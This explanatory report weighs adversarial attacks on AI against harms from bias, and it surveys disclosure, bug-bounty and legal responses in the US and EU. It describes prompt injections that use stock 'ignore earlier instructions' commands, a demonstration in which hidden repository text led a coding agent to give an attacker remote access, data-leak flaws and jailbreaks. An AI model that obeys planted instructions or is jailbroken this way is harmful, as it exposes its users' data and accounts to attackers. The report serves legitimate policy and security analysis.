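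Binance hasn't explained how the attackers subverted the tool. Its statement, which The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes, mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool but gives no details. These two articles also report that the attackers took over the engineers' wallets, while The Block reports that they took over devices, which fits better with the attackers finding a deployment permission there.

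The attackers may have planted text that the tool's model followed as instructions, which would make this a prompt injection. They may have exploited an ordinary software flaw, like the unchecked click in Claude for Chrome. That would still be an attack on the AI system, but not on its model. Or they may have used the engineer's account to request something the tool was designed to do. In that case the AI worked normally, and the failure was in Binance's access controls.

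It's also unclear how much the tool contributed. The attackers used it to reach the computer with the deployment permission, but they already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way there. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the use of Binance's own AI the only new part of the attack and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model".

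The Binance case is therefore a documented loss in which attackers compromised an AI tool, but it does not show that an adversarial attack on a model caused a $6.3 billion loss. The net loss should be smaller than that figure, since Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45%, by the time of its report.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that practical attackers prefer simple methods. They examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They couldn't identify any real attacker who used gradients, according to the summary of their view in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

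The finding still mostly holds. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for software that monitors networks for intruders. An outsider has no access to the model's gradients and usually can't query the model. Network traffic measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. Small changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient-based attacks.

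The year's attacks on language models were simple too. The injections Forcepoint reported used stock commands to ignore earlier instructions, and the wallet thief used Morse code. At Binance, the attackers began with a tampered download and a fake job interview.

This finding has two limits, though. Defenders seldom learn how an attacker chose an input, so someone could have used gradients undetected. An attacker may also be able to exploit the same weakness without gradients. According to the Gmail study, an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. Automated agents may make such searches easier, as they did when OpenAI's agents tried one route after another into Hugging Face. A company therefore takes a risk if it ignores every weakness researchers found with gradients, even if criminals never use gradients themselves.

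### Missing reports and alarming ones

The public record probably misses many attacks. An employee whose assistant leaked a file through EchoLeak might have noticed nothing wrong. Even when a victim notices a loss, it may be hard to tell whether an attack on the AI caused it.

People may also have reasons not to report an attack. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a fake interview has to admit to job hunting to report it. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he expects disclosure to be late and incomplete unless companies promise not to punish such employees.

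Incident lists can also exaggerate the problem by including demonstrations that had no victims. The OECD's incident monitor includes the wallet theft, but also *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN researchers. They hid instructions in a clean-looking code repository to make Anthropic's coding agent give an attacker remote access.

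Security companies produce much of the evidence and have an interest in alarming figures. After the Binance theft, 24/7 Wall St. told investors in *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) that security vendors stood to benefit as exchanges rushed to improve their defences. The alarm began before much evidence was available. On 30 October, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reported a prediction that the theft was the start of a wave of AI hacking. In *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published the same day, The National found no evidence that AI had been involved. Evidence of AI involvement appeared four days later, but it concerned the victim's AI, not the attackers'.

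Aim Security and Salt Labs both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in finding flaws, but the developers of Copilot and Manus could check the flaws these companies reported, and fixed them. Vendors' estimates of how common attacks are can't be checked as easily, so they deserve more caution than demonstrations do.

### Have attacks done more harm than bias?

In *Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Harjani and Sharma write that adversarial attacks arguably pose a greater threat than unintentional harm from bias. Their reasons are that few defences work well, leading AI companies devote too little to the problem, and regulators concentrate on unintentional harm.

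These reasons support giving attacks more attention, but they don't establish that attacks do more harm, because a neglected and hard problem can still cause less damage than a better-known one. Harjani and Sharma also define adversarial attacks to include "intentional misuse". Under that definition, the thefts in which criminals used AI might count as attacks, which would make attacks look much more costly.

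A fair comparison would leave out misuse, cover the same period for attacks and bias, and adjust for cause and under-reporting. One could estimate the total harm from either as

total harm ≈ Σ *h*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

summed over the recorded incidents. Here *h*ᵢ is the harm in incident *i*, *c*ᵢ is the share of it that wouldn't have happened without the attack or the bias, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that an incident of that kind gets into the record. If only one in ten similar incidents becomes public, each recorded one stands for ten.

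For the wallet theft, *h* is at most $200,000 and *c* is close to 1, so with *p* at one in ten it would add about $2 million to the total. For Binance, nobody outside the investigation can estimate *c*. The theft would add nothing if *c* were zero, but at least $63 million if *c* were only 1%. The estimated financial cost of attacks therefore depends almost entirely on the unknown value of *c* for Binance. The formula also can't account for kinds of incident that never get into the record.

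The harms from bias are harder to express in money, but many are well documented. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and the model gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality. Tens of thousands of families faced wrongful accusations or demands for repayment, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules and officials' decisions also caused much of the harm, so *c* is uncertain here too.

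*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that selected American patients for extra care. The program used the predicted cost of treatment as a measure of need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems applied programs of this type to about 200 million people a year.

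A single error by an AI system can cost as much as a successful attack. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The city later paid him $300,000, more than the wallet thief took. One false match doesn't prove bias, but tests of many face recognition programs have found more false matches for Black faces than for White ones.

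On this evidence, bias has harmed far more people than adversarial attacks have. The comparison probably understates the harm from attacks somewhat, because researchers can measure bias from a system's ordinary records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but usually learn of an attack only if someone detects and discloses it. Still, attacks would have to be very severely under-reported to close the gap, and patients who missed out on extra care because of bias seldom found out either.

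Harjani and Sharma's claim is more plausible as a forecast. They wrote it before many people had given agents access to their email and money, and the harm from attacks could grow quickly as that access spreads. However, they also wrote that the harm from bias "may or may not materialise", and by 2023 bias had already caused harm on a large scale.

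## Patching, reporting and legal duties

The last of the four premises for treating attacks as a separate class is that they need different remedies from bias and misuse. Companies, courts and regulators have to choose remedies, so how they sort these problems is some evidence about whether the premise is right.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

If the bank's website lets a customer open someone else's file by changing a number in the web address, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and update every server the same day. Musser and colleagues list four ways in which vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to differ from ordinary software flaws like this one.

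A flaw in a machine-learning model usually arises from the way the training data interacts with the training algorithm, so there may be no faulty line of code to find, and developers often can't predict the flaw before they finish training. Removing it may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and introduce new weaknesses. The flaw may also be short-lived or limited to one system. If a bank retrains its scoring model every week, a job title that flips a decision today may not work next week, and a defence designed for today's model may not work either. People may also disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability. Sunglasses make face recognition less reliable, but most people who wear them aren't trying to evade it.

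For these reasons, Musser and colleagues expect developers to rely less on remediation, which removes a flaw, and more on mitigation, which makes the flaw less likely to be exploited or limits the harm. They also expect developers to leave more systems running with known vulnerabilities. Flaws in the software around a model are often easier to deal with. For example, the bank can take a tool away from its assistant without retraining the model.

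Most of these differences between AI and ordinary software apply to bias too, since it often has the same causes. The difficulty of patching therefore doesn't distinguish attacks from bias.

### Existing processes or a compliance programme

Musser and colleagues recommend adapting three processes that security specialists already use, because they don't think the differences justify a new set. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities unique identifiers, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System helps people decide which to deal with first. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the details.

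In the 2019 Belfer Center report, Marcus Comiter argues that existing cybersecurity tools can't solve the problem of attacks on AI systems. He proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for businesses that handle card payments. Organisations would have to consider the risk of attack when deciding whether to use AI, make attacks harder to carry out, and plan how to respond to them. Regulators would require compliance for government systems, companies that sell AI to the government, and private uses where an attack could have severe consequences.

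The two proposals mostly apply at different times, so they conflict less than they appear to. Comiter's programme would start before an organisation deploys a system, while CVE identifiers and coordinated disclosure are useful once somebody has found a flaw. Musser and colleagues also want US agencies to write minimum security standards for AI.

The comparison with card payments is imperfect because good encryption protects card numbers, while adaptive attacks get past most injection filters. An inspector could check that the bank's assistant has a filter, but a certificate based on that check might reassure customers more than it should. Comiter's requirement to consider whether to use AI at all seems more valuable, since it doesn't depend on having a reliable defence.

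### When a flaw gets a CVE identifier

Musser and colleagues note that the CVE process generally lets a product's owner define what counts as a vulnerability in that product. A flaw in a model is therefore most likely to get a CVE identifier when it affects a named product whose owner accepts that it violates a security policy. The general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions doesn't meet those conditions, but EchoLeak did because it let outsiders take confidential material from a particular Microsoft product.

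In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry for a flaw in a machine learning model. It concerned Proofpoint's email protection, where an attacker could copy the spam filter's model and use the copy to get past the original. Entries for AI products have since appeared under the same categories as other software. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces one from January 2026 that rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists the cause as improper input validation. The entry records no known exploitation. It lists no version number because Microsoft hosts the service and customers have no copy to update.

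Ownership of a weakness can be harder to establish than it was in these cases, because one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third build it into a product. If the bank's assistant inherits a weakness from the original model, hundreds of other products may inherit it too, and it isn't obvious who should request an identifier or whether each product needs its own.

### Disclosing a flaw that nobody can fix

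Coordinated disclosure depends on the vendor using the period of secrecy to prepare a fix. For ordinary software, that period is getting shorter. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports to other vendors. The change applies to reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. One reason for the change is that when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

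Participants in the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report disagreed about what to do when a model's flaw can't be patched. One favored more secrecy, because publishing the flaw would help attackers while no repair existed. Another favored less, because secrecy is mainly useful while someone prepares a patch, and users who know about a flaw can protect themselves.

Whether a researcher should publish an attack probably depends on what they would disclose. If they report that hidden text can fool a bank's AI assistant, the bank can restrict the assistant's access, and attackers learn little new. Publishing the exact wording of an attack that works on every copy of a model helps attackers much more and gives the bank little extra protection.

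Company policies partly follow this distinction. Under its May 2026 policy on flaws in infrastructure and code, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. By contrast, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays for jailbreaks, requires a non-disclosure agreement. Participants need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already dealt with.

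### What companies pay researchers to find

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. The table compares how four companies handle three kinds of report.

| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and harmful output | Biased output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (severity ratings) | Critical or important if the attacker can take another user's data or act on their behalf | Content issue, with no severity rating | Content issue, with no severity rating |
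| Google (AI bounty, October 2025) | Covered when it leads to a listed harm, such as changing a victim's account | Excluded; Google asks for reports through the product | Not listed separately; content concerns go through the product |
| OpenAI (safety bounty, March 2026) | Covered if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | Not listed |
| Anthropic (several programmes, 2026) | Not listed separately; the main bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded from the main bounty, but separate programmes cover some jailbreaks | Not listed; the main bounty excludes problems with model responses |

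Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI severity ratings as an extension of those it already used for other software. In the current version, Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. The table shows no severity for an injection that only influences the model's output.

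Microsoft's scheme rates an attack by the damage it does rather than the technique used, so the loan applicant's hidden text could get different ratings at different banks. If the text only produced a favourable recommendation, it would get no severity rating, although it would still technically be an attack. If it made the assistant use the loan officer's privileges to mark an income as verified, it could be rated critical or important.

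Broad categories can produce odd ratings of an attack's damage. Copying a highly confidential model is rated critical, while membership inference is rated moderate at most, even though it can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

Google also looks mainly at the effect on a victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, whereas TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* mentions them among the vulnerabilities covered. The reports probably differ because Google doesn't pay for an injection that merely changes an answer, but does pay for one that leaks data or alters an account. The top basic reward, $20,000, is for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

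Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from an earlier version of the programme. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so the harm to users is hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters when only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The number of possible jailbreaks may also be infinite, so fixing them all may be impossible. In *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025), Kotsovinos and Flynn add that reports made inside the product capture details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need for retraining.

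These are reasons why paying for individual reports is a poor way to deal with jailbreaks, but they don't imply that jailbreaks are harmless or accidental. The second and third may also apply to injections, but an injection that leaks a customer's file has an identifiable victim, and the company can often close the route the file took.

Flaws can also be hard to reproduce. Google's staff may not know whether a report is wrong or describes a flaw that appears once in a hundred tries. If they tried the prompt 20 times, they would have only about an 18% chance of seeing such a flaw. OpenAI (2026) avoids this problem by requiring an injection to work at least 50% of the time, so five tries would nearly always reproduce it. This is a sensible rule for handling reports but a poor measure of risk. An injection that works 1% of the time would fail the test but could still succeed against some users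 if an attacker sent it to enough inboxes.

### Rating jailbreaks by the misuse they allow

Anthropic's jailbreak programmes focus on areas where misuse could be especially harmful. One pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of prompts) that gets detailed answers to harmful questions about biology. In July 2026, Anthropic opened another for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its model Fable 5. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a government had banned the model after such a jailbreak was discovered.

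Anthropic is also developing a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its four criteria are the capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a practical weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). The added capability depends on what attackers can already do. In an example reported by IT Brief New Zealand, using a jailbreak to find a software flaw before its disclosure would have been a major gain, but finding the same flaw afterwards counts as no gain because ordinary scanners and existing models can do it.

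The scale therefore measures the severity of an attack by the misuse it makes possible. This fits jailbreaks, which combine an attack with misuse, and it suggests that the two can't have entirely separate remedies. A developer needs security testers to find a jailbreak and people who understand biology or hacking to judge how serious it is.

Bias gets a different response from both. Microsoft puts unfair output in the same group as malicious uses, although a system can be unfair without being attacked. Outside testers can still help with bias. Musser and colleagues note that the early bug bounties for AI models mostly concerned fairness, including one Twitter ran in 2021. These practices support the claim that attacks often need their own remedies, but they don't show that any remedy applies only to attacks.

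### Unauthorised access in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal anti-hacking law in the US. Many of its provisions apply only if someone accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. These provisions fit someone who logs in with a stolen password much better than a loan applicant who attacks a bank's AI system through a PDF the bank asked for.

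In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed these provisions. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for this purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who breaks a chatbot's terms of use by asking for a fraudulent letter probably hasn't accessed the chatbot without authorisation. Jailbreaking is a harder case because it defeats a technical restriction, but that restriction limits what the chatbot outputs rather than who may use it.

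Another provision, which looks more promising, covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An attacker can violate this provision without first gaining unauthorised access.

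The two routes lead to different results for different attacks. The table gives plausible readings of the law, not rulings by courts.

| Attack | Unauthorised access? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a credit model through permitted queries | Probably not | Probably not, since the model still works |
| Hidden text that makes an assistant mark an income as verified | Doubtful, since the bank invited the upload | Plausible, since it creates a false record |
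| An email that makes an assistant leak files | Arguable, since the attacker gets the files through someone else's access | Doubtful, since the files don't change |
| Queries that use up a system's computation | Probably not, if anyone may send queries | Plausible, since others can't use the system |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Probably not | Doubtful, since the attacker sends nothing to the car in the ordinary sense |

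Musser and colleagues advise against a new law on attacking AI, partly because it could easily be too broad. They note that other laws already apply to many of the harms. A prosecutor might struggle to bring a hacking charge against the person who altered the stop sign, but could probably charge them with endangerment if somebody got hurt. Wire fraud law could cover many attacks that cause financial losses. It could also cover the bank employee who uses an assistant to write fraudulent letters, so the same law can apply to both attacks and misuse.

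Researchers who look for flaws face some legal risk. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies can also reduce the risk by authorising tests, and Anthropic's bounty policy promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. However, a promise that covers only security research may not protect a researcher who tests a credit model for racial bias, because such bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

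US law covers the owner of a vulnerable system less fully. When Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023, several agencies had issued guidance on AI and discrimination, but guidance on AI security was still vague. The Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices could cover both. A lender could be deceiving customers if it falsely advertised its model as unbiased, or if it called the model secure despite foreseeable weaknesses. Musser and colleagues warn that the Commission's authority over poor security is uncertain, particularly when it relies on unfairness rather than deception.

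### Bias and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts direct duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's scoring model would count, and its loan assistant probably would too.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

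Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and confidentiality attacks. The 2021 draft that Musser and colleagues quote mentioned poisoned data and adversarial examples, but not poisoned components or confidentiality attacks. The final text doesn't name prompt injection, though an injection could reasonably count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

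The two articles require different evidence. The bank's supplier can study a dataset it already has to comply with Article 10, but for Article 15 it also has to consider inputs that nobody has sent yet. Article 15's reference to unauthorised third parties may not cover a supplier that builds a backdoor into its own model, because the supplier isn't a third party in the ordinary sense.

Some cases fall under both articles. If a saboteur poisons a credit model's training data to make it discriminate against women, Article 10 covers the resulting bias in the data and Article 15 covers the poisoning.

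Other duties cover several kinds of harm. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. This can include careless use as well as deliberate harm. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a discriminatory model and a successful attack under the same rule.

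The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The new dates still stood in early December 2026.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must do adversarial testing, reduce those risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The testing duty covers jailbreaks, whether the developer sees them as attacks or as a route to misuse.
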